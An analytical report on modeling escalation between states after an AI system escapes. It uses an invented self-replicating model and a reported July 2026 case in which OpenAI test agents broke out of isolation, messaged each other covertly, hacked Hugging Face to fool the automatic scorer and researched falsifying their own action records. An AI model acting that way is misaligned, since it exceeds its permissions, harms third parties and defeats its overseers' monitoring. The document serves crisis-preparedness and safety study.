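# Modeling escalation between states in a crisis triggered by a dangerous AI system

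## The crisis to be modeled and the ideas used to model it

Escalation modeling is a way of working out, step by step, how a dispute between states could grow worse. Strategists developed it during the Cold War, mainly to think about nuclear war. It can also be used to study what governments might do to one another after a dangerous AI system comes to light. The running case, an invented example, shows how a technical failure could turn into a conflict. A company in State A has built a powerful AI model. At hour 0 one copy escapes onto outside computers and starts copying itself. The number of copies doubles every 10 hours, and some run on servers in State B, A's rival. The company notices at hour 30 but doesn't tell A's government until hour 48. B detects intrusions at hour 36, when about 12 copies exist. For the next 12 hours, B's officials know that someone is inside their networks, while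 A's officials know nothing. If B demands an explanation during that time, A will sincerely deny responsibility, and B will have little reason to believe it. Investigators do not establish the cause until hour 168, a week after the escape. By then B may have cut its network links to A, struck back at A's computers or put troops on alert, and A will have had to decide how to respond.

"Model" can mean either the AI system or the analyst's simplified picture of the crisis, which this report calls the escalation model. The escalation model covers the choices governments make after the trigger, the event that starts the crisis. Explaining why the copy escaped is a job for engineers, and the escalation model includes only what each government knows or believes about the cause at a given hour. At hour 40, nobody has found the true cause, so B's cabinet acts on a guess. It will probably respond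 the same way to two very different failures if they look alike from B's side.

### What counts as a loss of control

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a copy on a foreign server works as well as the original. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Exfiltration is the removal of the weights from their owner's systems. Thieves can exfiltrate the weights, or the model can do so itself while acting as an agent, which is called self-exfiltration.

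This report uses "loss of control" to mean a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and found no agreed one. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat the loss as necessarily permanent. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Under the bill's wording, the running case is a loss of control from hour 0. Under the Singapore wording, it may never become one if the company can still find and delete the copies. Two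 governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether control has been lost.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and containing it is possible but difficult and perhaps very expensive. Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The scale is useful for sorting incidents by how much harm a system does and how long the harm lasts, but it does not measure how much an incident alarms a government. A handful of copies that damage nothing would rank as a deviation, yet if B found them on a military network, they might frighten its government more than a costly failure in a bank.

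### Thresholds and Kahn's ladder

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the American research organization RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, even a small technical change can be escalation if one side considers it significant, and more shooting is not escalation if both sides regard it as more of the same. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defense target purely because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had not seen cruise missiles in that conflict before and took their use as a major escalation. On RAND's account, thresholds are subjective, and a government often does not know where its own lie until someone crosses one.

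The usual way to set out the possible steps is an escalation ladder, a list of actions ordered from mild to extreme. Herman Kahn's *On Escalation: Metaphors and Scenarios* (2010, first published in 1965) contains the most famous one, which the strategist designed with 44 rungs for a confrontation between nuclear superpowers. According to Prospect magazine, the first three rungs are "subcrisis maneuvering", which means diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. A "Don't Rock the Boat" threshold separates these from the traditional crises, which run from a confrontation of wills at rung 4 to dramatic military confrontations at rung 9. A review in The New York Review of Books placed the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at only about rung 9 and the start of evacuations at rung 17. Intense crises lead up to the nuclear threshold, followed by what Kahn called bizarre crises and exemplary central attacks.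 More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons, and the top rung is "spasm or insensate war".

Kahn wrote, in a passage that the Hudson Institute reprints, that the nuclear threshold is easier to define and understand than any other limit in war once fighting has begun. He also thought that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken it so much that it would no longer be a strong barrier in an intense dispute. A ladder for AI crises needs its own rungs and thresholds, and modelers cannot assume that any of them will be as clear to both sides as the nuclear threshold.

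Kahn presented the escalation ladder only as "a methodological device", a convenient list of options, and stressed that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, none of them inevitable. RAND criticized the ladder for ranking actions that have no agreed order. Nobody can say in general, for example, whether the first bombing of a city is more or less extreme than the first gas attack on a military target. A ladder also implies that escalation takes effort, whereas states can slide into a worse conflict without meaning to. RAND preferred the image of people crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the most extreme violence at the bottom. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, adds that states can skip rungs and that two rivals can stand on different rungs at the same moment. In the running case, B might cut off a group of A's servers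 and consider this routine, while A, whose hospitals and banks use those servers, counts it as an attack.

De-escalation differs from escalation in more than direction. Kahn observed that one aggressive party can start a quarrel, but it usually takes two to make an agreement. RAND similarly notes that conflicts often escalate by accident but almost never de-escalate that way.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

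RAND classifies escalation by how it comes about. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to be better off. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British war economy. Germany miscalculated, as Britain fought on and the United States entered the war much sooner than Germany had expected.

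Inadvertent escalation happens when a state deliberately takes an action without realizing that the other side will see it as crossing a threshold. In late 1950, American-led United Nations forces pushed back a North Korean invasion and advanced into North Korea. Washington considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it. Chinese leaders found the advance intolerable and sent in their army, which led to two more years of war. They had tried to warn the Americans, but too subtly, and did not know that the warning had failed. Historians long believed that the approach to the Yalu River, on China's border, provoked the intervention. Later work on Chinese records suggests that the real threshold was the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, far south of the Yalu. If so, advancing into North Korea would have crossed the threshold even if the forces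 had stayed away from the Chinese border.

Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in authority intended. On August 24, 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. Threats can deter a deliberate step but not an inadvertent one, because the state taking an inadvertent step does not know that it faces a choice. The remedy in that case is to make thresholds clear in advance. RAND recommends training, firm rules for the forces and good command arrangements to guard against accidents. These remedies can conflict. For example, putting forces on high alert may deter an attack but make an accident more likely, and efforts to reassure a rival may persuade it that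 its opponent is unwilling to fight.

Real crises mix these kinds of escalation, and the running case does so from the start. The AI's escape is an accident. If B mistakes it for an operation by A's intelligence services and retaliates, B acts deliberately but on false information, which RAND treats as a borderline form resembling accidental escalation. Johnson describes a similar case in which a third party disguises a cyberattack on a state's nuclear command systems, and the victim takes it for the prelude to a strike by its main adversary. RAND's advice on accidents is less useful in the running case because it assumes that the people who might cause an accident are soldiers under orders. Here they work for a private company, and A's government may have no rules for them.

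### Shared risk and the fear of being attacked first

A threat normally works only if the other side believes the threatener will carry it out, and a threat to start a ruinous war over a modest provocation is hard to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described a kind of threat that avoids this difficulty, "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatening state takes steps that make war more likely, through a false alarm, panic or a misreading, rather than promising to start one. The outcome is partly outside its control, so an opponent who doubts that anyone would choose war may still fear an accidental one.

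Schelling calculated how likely the disaster must be for a threat of this kind to deter. Suppose the opponent values a successful advance at 1, holding back at 0 and the disaster at −X. If advancing brings the disaster with probability π, its expected value is (1 − π) − πX, which is negative when π is greater than 1/(1 + X). If the disaster is 19 times as bad as the advance is good, any risk above 5 percent should deter. A smaller threat is also safer to make, because if a threat with a 5 percent risk fails to deter, the state that made it still has a 95 percent chance of escaping the disaster.

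Schelling also warned that governments that come through a crisis unharmed have learned little about the odds in the next, just as a person who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to conclude that the game is safe. According to Prospect, Kahn had written in 1960 as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, but grew more confident after the Cuban missile crisis. By Schelling's reasoning, that one good outcome was weak evidence for changing his mind.

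In the running case, the element of chance is present even though nobody has made a threat, because the copies spread and do damage under nobody's direction. Either government could try to exploit the shared danger, for instance by refusing to help with containment until the other makes a concession. But the tactic fits this case badly. In Schelling's account, the risk puts pressure on the opponent because the opponent can lower it by withdrawing or settling. Here, the copies would keep doubling until somebody removed them, whatever A and B agreed.

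Fear can also drive a crisis when neither side wants to gain anything. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational parties could frighten each other into a fight. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and each layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to fire first. Strategists use the term crisis stability for the opposite condition, in which neither side would gain by attacking first or fears the other's attack enough to do so.

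Schelling modeled the story by giving each player some chance of attacking for no good reason and letting both know the probabilities, and he found no spiral of fear. Both players attacked if the basic danger was large enough to make shooting first worthwhile for either of them, and otherwise neither did. The layers of "he thinks that I think" added nothing. The first-strike calculation is the numerical test for which outcome applies in a given crisis. The result depends on both players staying calm and sharing knowledge of the basic danger. Schelling noted that the situation is different when people shoot from nervousness, because each one's fright then gives the other more to fear. At hour 36, B lacks the shared knowledge, and nobody can guarantee that both sides will stay calm.

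### Misreading the other side

Governments have to infer each other's preferences, which Schelling's players already know. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how these inferences go wrong, and his *War and Misperception* (1988) compares two models of conflict. In the deterrence model, based on the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates its opponents' will to fight, so the danger lies in looking weak. In the spiral model, based on the First World War, two states that could have settled their differences see each other as a menace, and each confirms the other's belief by relying on threats. The models recommend opposite policies because firmness prevents war in the first but helps cause it in the second.

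Jervis did not think theory could settle the choice between them, because it depends on what a particular adversary wants. But he judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and assume others know it too. As American troops approached the Yalu, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene in self-defense, because he assumed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility.

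Jervis's earlier article, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), contains two ideas that closely fit an AI incident. He argued that governments tend to think a rival is more centrally directed and disciplined than it really is, partly because they see only what the rival does and not the muddle behind it. They also tend to mistake unauthorized acts by the other side's agents for official policy. In the late 1880s, the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their own representatives there behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own representatives were obeying instructions and that the other side's conduct reflected a decision at the top. B's officials would have to resist the same inference about intrusions by software that a company in A built, and they would have less evidence to work with.

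Suspicion may still be justified. Jervis pointed out that rising hostility is not by itself evidence of a spiral. Between the United States and Japan in the 1930s, for example, the exchange of threats mostly revealed an existing conflict of aims. B's suspicion could likewise be correct, since a state might well release such a system on purpose and call it an accident. Jervis also allowed that a government might reasonably keep its bias toward suspicion if it thought trusting an enemy would be far worse than quarreling with a friend. When the uncertainty persists, he advised choosing policies that do not fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong, though he admitted that neither officials nor scholars had fully worked out how to do this.

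### What an escalation model can and cannot deliver

This kind of analysis is most useful when it identifies a dangerous step that nobody had recognized as dangerous. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen worked through what NATO would do in a purely conventional war in Europe. As RAND recounts his argument, NATO would attack Soviet air-defense radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic, both for ordinary military reasons. Moscow would then see its early warning and its ability to retaliate weakening at the same time, and might use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. Posen reached this conclusion without estimating how likely the war was. The Soviet government was very unlikely to point out the danger itself, because a government that explains such a fear reveals a weakness.

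The same exercise on the running case shows what information is missing and which preparations would help. B's response depends on whether it can distinguish an undirected copy from a foreign operation, and A does not know whether B can. A's first statement depends on a company that has no fixed duty to report. A reporting rule, or a hotline B could use to ask questions before acting, would change the crisis more easily than anything either state could do at hour 40.

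It is much harder to forecast escalation with reliable probabilities. Kahn conceded that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong", and the preface to his book, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Herman Kahn* (2009), presents it as a source of introductory and heuristic frameworks. Nuclear crises have been few, and states have even less experience of confronting each other over an escaped AI system. RAND doubts that American leaders could say how they would respond to the destruction of their satellites until it happened. Even a stated probability is nearly impossible to check. As Jervis noted, someone who thinks an event will happen nine times out of ten is not refuted when it fails to happen once. In Schelling's surprise-attack model, the chance of an unprovoked attack is an input, so any percentage the model produces rests on a guess.

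Comparisons between scenarios are more reliable than estimates of probability. An analyst may not know whether B would retaliate in one in ten such crises or one in three, but can still show that if the company had told A's government at hour 30, A's officials would have known of the escape six hours before B found the intrusions instead of twelve hours after.

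## Specifying the trigger: what happened, who knows it and how bad it is

The comparison between telling A's government at hour 30 and at hour 48 works only because the running case fixes when each party learns of the escape. An analyst should write down such facts before modeling anyone's reaction. Otherwise the analyst gives the modeled governments his or her own knowledge, and a cabinet that knows nobody ordered the copies to act will behave far more calmly than a real one would. To guard against this, the analyst can use a trigger sheet, a one-page record of the starting event. It sets out what happened, who suffers, whom they are likely to blame, whether the harm is continuing and how severe it is. A separate part lists what each party knows or believes at each hour, including its mistaken beliefs.

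### Four kinds of trigger

A dangerous AI system can come to light in at least four ways.

| Trigger | Who suffers | Who gets the blame | Does the harm continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals a model's weights | The company and its home state, which now face a rival with the same model | The thief, if investigators can identify it | The theft ends, but the loss is permanent because the thief can copy the weights |
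| A model copies itself out | Owners of the computers it runs on, in any country | The company that built it and, by extension, that company's government | Yes, and it grows until someone removes every copy |
| Uncontrolled agents cause damage | Owners of the systems they break into or disrupt | An unknown attacker at first, then whoever was running the agents | Until the operator stops them, if they still run on its machines |
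| A state discovers a rival's dangerous project | Nobody yet | The rival government | No harm has begun, but the fear grows as the project advances |

It also matters what the accused state could do to end the crisis. A company that has lost control of agents on its own machines can switch them off, and the victim can check, because the attacks stop. A thief could promise to delete the stolen weights, but nobody could confirm that it had kept no copy. A state whose secret project has been discovered can halt the work, but its rival would want inspections before believing it and may not want to reveal the spying that exposed the project. If copies of A's system have escaped to B's servers, A can remove them only by breaking in or by getting B's help at the time when B trusts it least.

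Two governments can also see the same event as different types of trigger. In the running case, copies of A's most valuable model are on servers in B, where B's engineers could take the weights for themselves, so officials in A might see a theft. Officials in B see an intrusion, and once their engineers examine the copies, they may conclude that A has been building something more dangerous than they knew. The trigger sheet should therefore record the type of event as each government sees it, as well as its actual type.

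### Three scales of severity

Several researchers have tried to rank AI incidents by how bad they are. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They start from seven indicators, kinds of behavior that could signal a coming loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behavior. The warning level depends on where and how often people observe them:

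- At level 0, nobody has observed any.
- At level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests.
- At level 2, isolated incidents occur in systems that people are actually using, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- At level 3, incidents in use form a consistent pattern across different deployments.
- Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
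- At level 5, controls have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work.

These levels mostly describe the general condition of AI systems, much as a terrorism alert describes a country's situation rather than a particular bomb. At hour 36, B's officials can use the level only as context. If runaway systems are already common, for example, the officials will find it easier to believe a claim by A that its model escaped by itself.

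Apollo Research's scale rates single events, from deviation through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues place each scenario on two axes, severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has started). They plotted 12 scenarios from earlier literature, using economic impact as a stand-in for both. The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control is the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify a national-level event. An incident could fall well below that threshold and still be a national emergency in a smaller country. The persistence axis is more useful to B, because it helps B judge whether it can safely wait for an explanation.

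Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from the response to an incident rather than the damage. He separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, since only the former call for a response plan. He divides the costly ones by cause. In adversarial incidents, the AI system itself works to undermine human control. These call for deliberate steps of increasing force, each of which stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. In accidental incidents, people lose control because they depend on AI or because many systems interact faster than people can supervise. These call for circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash.

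Gruetzemacher's three classes are based on how much infrastructure the response has to disrupt. A Class 0 response affects at most a single data center. A Class 1 response restricts critical infrastructure, for instance by shutting down cloud regions or cutting network links. A Class 2 response is a widespread emergency shutdown that can include electric power, and he expects it to disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

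The class should matter to a foreign government because a Class 1 response by A could cut off B's banks and hospitals along with the escaped copies. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics out of his framework, but he notes that a system spread across borders would require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

Gruetzemacher's distinction between adversarial and accidental incidents is less helpful to B, and it can mislead because "adversarial" describes the AI system's conduct, not any state's intentions. A model that copies itself to avoid human control is an adversarial incident in his terms, but a crisis that grows out of it begins by accident in RAND's terms because no government intended it. B's cabinet mainly wants to know whether A's government was behind the intrusion, which none of the three scales covers. They also don't record whose territory the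 copies are on, whether any have reached military networks, or whether the owner can still switch them off. The trigger sheet needs a separate line for each of these questions.

### What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026

The best real test of such a sheet is the incident that OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21, 2026. The company was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents running two of the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, without being told to do either.

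According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident, and that those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Between July 11 and July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

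OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders took an internal software service offline after finding that agents had taken it over. Tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

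Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and mentioned that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions, but neither was correct. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On July 19 a new alarm inside OpenAI led its staff to stolen login credentials, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that some of these matched the ones its attacker had taken. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21.

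### Who knew, and the gaps in the record

The US government seems to have learned of the attack before anyone knew who was responsible. In Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries a Reuters investigation, a person familiar with the matter says Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI alerted Hugging Face. The FBI declined to comment, and an OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters reporting contained several inaccuracies but would not specify them.

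It is harder to tell when Washington learned that the agents were OpenAI's. One unnamed person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI had briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement. If that is right and OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, it must have briefed the administration on July 20 or 21. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) confirms that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had received a briefing by July 23, but does not give the date.

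The public timeline does not show when foreign governments learned of the incident. OpenAI's dated summary lists 16 events between May 12 and July 19, and none is a notice to any government. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reports that within days the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed a related problem in which a model it was examining had tried to hack its own testing systems. The institute's statement does not establish whether the British government had advance word about Hugging Face. An analyst reconstructing the case should assume that most governments found out from the news on July 21, and mark this as an assumption.

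The same gap could recur. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that in early August the White House presented companies with a framework for overseeing the most powerful models, and that the final copy contained no process for reporting incidents to the public.

Even accounts of the basic facts kept changing. Hugging Face's co-founder had dated the intrusion to July 11–13, but the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported that by July 29 the company had moved the start of the hacking back to July 9. In mid-September, researchers quoted in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. Explanations of the agents' motive changed too. In July, OpenAI believed that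 the agents were trying to get the test's answers. In August, METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August summary still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver, though it also describes agents that continued the attack because of what they thought the scorer checked.

Much of this record relies on OpenAI's own statements. The METR investigators spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, so their account of the agents' behavior is fairly strong. But their assignment excluded OpenAI's investigation process and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so they could not confirm what OpenAI's staff knew at each point. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information, although METR reported that nothing important to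 its conclusions was missing except where noted.

The severity scales rate the July incident differently. It fits level 1 of the Institute for Security and Technology's scale because the agents were in a controlled test. But the agents also acquired resources without permission, researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and did measurable harm to a company outside the test, which all point to level 4. On Apollo's scale, the incident looks like a deviation because the known damage was limited and both companies contained it. Under Gruetzemacher's framework, stopping the tests and cleaning up some servers is a Class 0 response, though the incident may not qualify at all because he restricts the framework to catastrophic cases.

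### A Chinese reading of the incident

For an escalation model, the most important reaction is that of a rival state. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, concluded from the attack that autonomous agents are becoming more capable and that countries need to cooperate when AI systems fail unexpectedly. Xiao Qian, the deputy head of an international security research center at Beijing's Tsinghua University, also stressed that an open Chinese model had helped contain the incident. Hugging Face did use one, GLM-5.2, to analyze the attack after American commercial models refused to process the malicious code, but Hugging Face described the model's role as forensic.

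Xiao went on to describe almost exactly the danger in the running case. Amid distrust, she wrote, a government may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and an accident could set off retaliation. She also pointed to an "expertise-authority gap": the people who understand advanced AI mostly work for companies and universities, while governments hold the power to manage a crisis. She proposed only a set of designated emergency contact points between agencies. That same month, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

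This is one analyst's view, not an official position, and she wrote it six weeks after OpenAI had explained what happened. It shows how a well-informed Chinese observer interpreted an accident that had already been traced to its source and had done no reported damage in China. Her article also describes tensions between the US and China that might make the reaction to a similar accident much less favorable. China's national vulnerability database had identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba had banned the model internally, and the US Treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

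The July incident was also an easy case in other ways. Hugging Face is based in New York, so the same government had authority over both OpenAI, which owned the attacking agents, and the main victim. The agents operated from OpenAI's own test machines, and the company could stop them by ending the tests. Al Jazeera reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his staff strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. B's government would have much less reason to rule out malicious intent.

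### The trigger sheet for the running case

Everything in this sheet is invented. The true trigger is a model that copied itself out. The number of copies doubles every 10 hours, so after t hours there are 2^(t/10) if nobody removes any. That would be about 114,000 by hour 168. This figure is best treated as a ceiling, because the copies would probably run short of suitable hardware and both governments would have been deleting them for days.

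The victims are the owners of the computers involved, in B and elsewhere. The harm is ongoing, and B is likely to blame A's government. The first two days fall within what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet spread widely enough to survive a determined cleanup. A Class 0 response might still work at hour 30, if the company can find all eight copies that exist by then and gain access to the machines they run on. Once some copies are out of its reach in B, the company cannot complete the cleanup alone.

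Several things remain unknown to everyone in the first two days:

- how many of the copies are in B, and whether any have reached a military or government network
- what they have damaged or taken
- whether they are working together
- whether thieves removed the first copy or the model escaped by itself
- whether deleting every known copy would end the incident

| Hour | Copies, if nobody removes any | The company | A's government | B's government |
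|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | Knows that a copy is running outside its systems; unsure whether someone stole it | Knows nothing | Knows nothing |
| 36 | 12 | Still investigating; unaware that B has noticed anything | Knows nothing, and would sincerely deny involvement | Knows that someone is inside its networks; suspects A's intelligence services |
| 48 | 28 | Has reported the escape | Knows that a model is loose; may suspect that B stole it | Has been suspicious for 12 hours; may take any explanation for a cover story |
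| 168 | Up to 114,000 | Knows the cause | Knows that the escape was an accident | Can read the findings, but may not trust them if they come from A |

At hour 48 each government may see itself as the victim. If A has already denied involvement, its honest account will look like a change of story. By hour 168 A knows the cause, but B may still be unsure because it has to decide whether to believe investigators it did not choose.

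The first entry is probably the least realistic. In the running case, the company discovers the escape six hours before B does. But at Hugging Face the victim found the intrusion first, and OpenAI took about 11 days, from July 8 to July 19, to notice that anything was wrong after its agents reached the internet. If A's company were equally slow, B would have suspected a foreign attack for more than nine days before anyone in A could explain what had happened. An analyst should therefore run the case again with the company discovering the escape after B does.

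## Building a ladder of government responses

Once the trigger sheet is filled in, the analyst can work out what each government might do next. The usual tool is an escalation ladder like Kahn's, but much shorter and built for one crisis.

The analyst begins by listing every action a government could realistically take, including routine ones such as asking a question through an embassy. Exercises are a good source of these actions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. The list should therefore note what a government would have to believe to choose each action.

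Next, the analyst orders the actions from mild to extreme as the other side would see them, rather than by the damage they do. Gruetzemacher, by contrast, ranks containment measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. He borrows the ladder from nuclear strategy, but uses it mainly to match the response to the danger and to settle who must authorize each step. His ladder suits the officials carrying out the containment, but a foreign government may care more about whose territory they do it on.

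The analyst then marks the thresholds. Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, a briefing on US cyber strategy, lists what makes a threshold strong: a treaty with penalties, an agreed definition, a long precedent, or a public commitment that would be damaging to abandon. Thresholds are also stronger when the acts that cross them are overt and have direct effects. A threshold may depend on the means used, as the nuclear threshold does, or on the effects, such as harm to civilians.

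Schneider puts diplomacy, sanctions, spying, and cyber operations with purely virtual effects near the bottom of her ladder. Blockades and invasions are near the top, just below nuclear use. She gives no fixed place to cyber operations that have violent, strategic or overt effects, or to those that target nuclear command systems. An escaped AI could carry out either kind without anyone having ordered it.

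Finally, the analyst notes how the government could stop or reverse each action, and what the other side would need to see before it de-escalated too. AI containment makes this unusually hard. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on ordinary devices and restart when restrictions end, so he would keep each step in place until verification. B might demand that A de-escalate long before A thinks it is safe.

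It would help to agree on a test in advance. In the running case, one active copy would become about 28 in two days, so two days without new activity would be fair evidence that no active copies were left, though there could still be dormant ones.

### The ladder for deterring a rival's project

The best-known escalation ladder for AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states restrain one another's most dangerous AI projects by the threat of sabotage. Their fear is that one state will build an AI far more capable than people, then either dominate its rivals or lose control of it. A rival that saw this coming could act in steps:

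- espionage, to learn how far the project has gone
- covert sabotage, for instance by insiders who tamper with training data or hackers who quietly spoil a training run
- open cyberattacks on such targets as a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant
- physical strikes on data centers, which the three think are probably unnecessary
- wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI

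Each step increases the pressure on the rival, which can end it by halting its project. The ladder also needs usable lower rungs. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, a state that cannot do enough damage through sabotage may see few alternatives to force. Whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace depends partly on whether either side gains by moving first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang designed this ladder to stop a project that a government controls and can choose to end. Neither government can choose to end an escaped system, and bombing the data center where the company trained the model would not remove any of the escaped copies.

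The MAIM ladder still matters to an analyst because officials in B may know it. Suppose one of the infected servers is in a data center where B trains its own models. If A's operators break in to delete a copy, B's officials will see foreign hackers inside an AI facility, which is what covert sabotage would look like.

### A ladder for the running case

A ladder of responses to an escaped AI system needs one column for what State A does and another for how State B may interpret it. Everything in this table is invented.

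| What State A does to contain the AI | How State B may read it |
|---|---|
| 1. Isolates its own data centers from outside networks | A is protecting itself before an attack, or hiding evidence |
| 2. Asks B to isolate a list of servers | A knows which machines are infected, so A must have infected them; or A wants B to switch off systems it needs |
| 3. Enters B's servers to delete copies | The intrusion is continuing, and A's government is certainly behind this part of it |
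| 4. Cuts network links that carry B's traffic | A has begun a blockade, or is trying to blind B before a strike |
| 5. Destroys data centers in B that it cannot clean remotely | A has started a war |

Most of the danger starts at the third rung. A's engineers see deleting the copies as the gentlest effective remedy, because it touches only infected machines and leaves B's hospitals and banks online. But B has been watching intruders in its networks since hour 36. If A's operators enter at hour 50, they will probably use some of the same weaknesses that the model used, and they will erase files that B's investigators want as evidence. Even if A is telling the truth about the model, it will have carried out a state cyber operation against B.

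States do enter foreign networks without starting a war. *What a U.S. Operation Against Russian Trolls Predicts About Escalation in Cyberspace* (Borghard, 2019) cites a Washington Post report that US Cyber Command did so in the fall of 2018 to block the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that spread political propaganda online. That operation had one target, whereas A's operators would be searching for copies wherever the model had gone, perhaps on military machines. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible US-China crisis, examines the danger that one side will mistake the other's spying for preparation for an attack. A search for escaped copies would look much like that spying and could be misread in the same way.

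An analyst can use the doubling time to compare this risk with the benefit. If A deletes a fraction *f* of the copies, the number returns to its old level after 10 × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) hours. Deleting half gives a delay of 10 hours, deleting 90 percent about 33, and deleting 99 percent about 66. Suppose that 14 of the 28 copies at hour 48 are in B, and A secretly deletes 13 of them. The remaining copy will replace them within about 38 hours, and B may have discovered the operation by then. Unless A can find almost every copy, it takes the full diplomatic risk for only a short delay.

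Asking B for help lets A avoid breaking into B's servers, but even a polite request can look suspicious. A can list the servers that hold copies only if it can trace them, and B will wonder what else A can see. If B contains the copies itself and its engineers keep one to study, A may suspect theft.

### Technical options against a rogue AI

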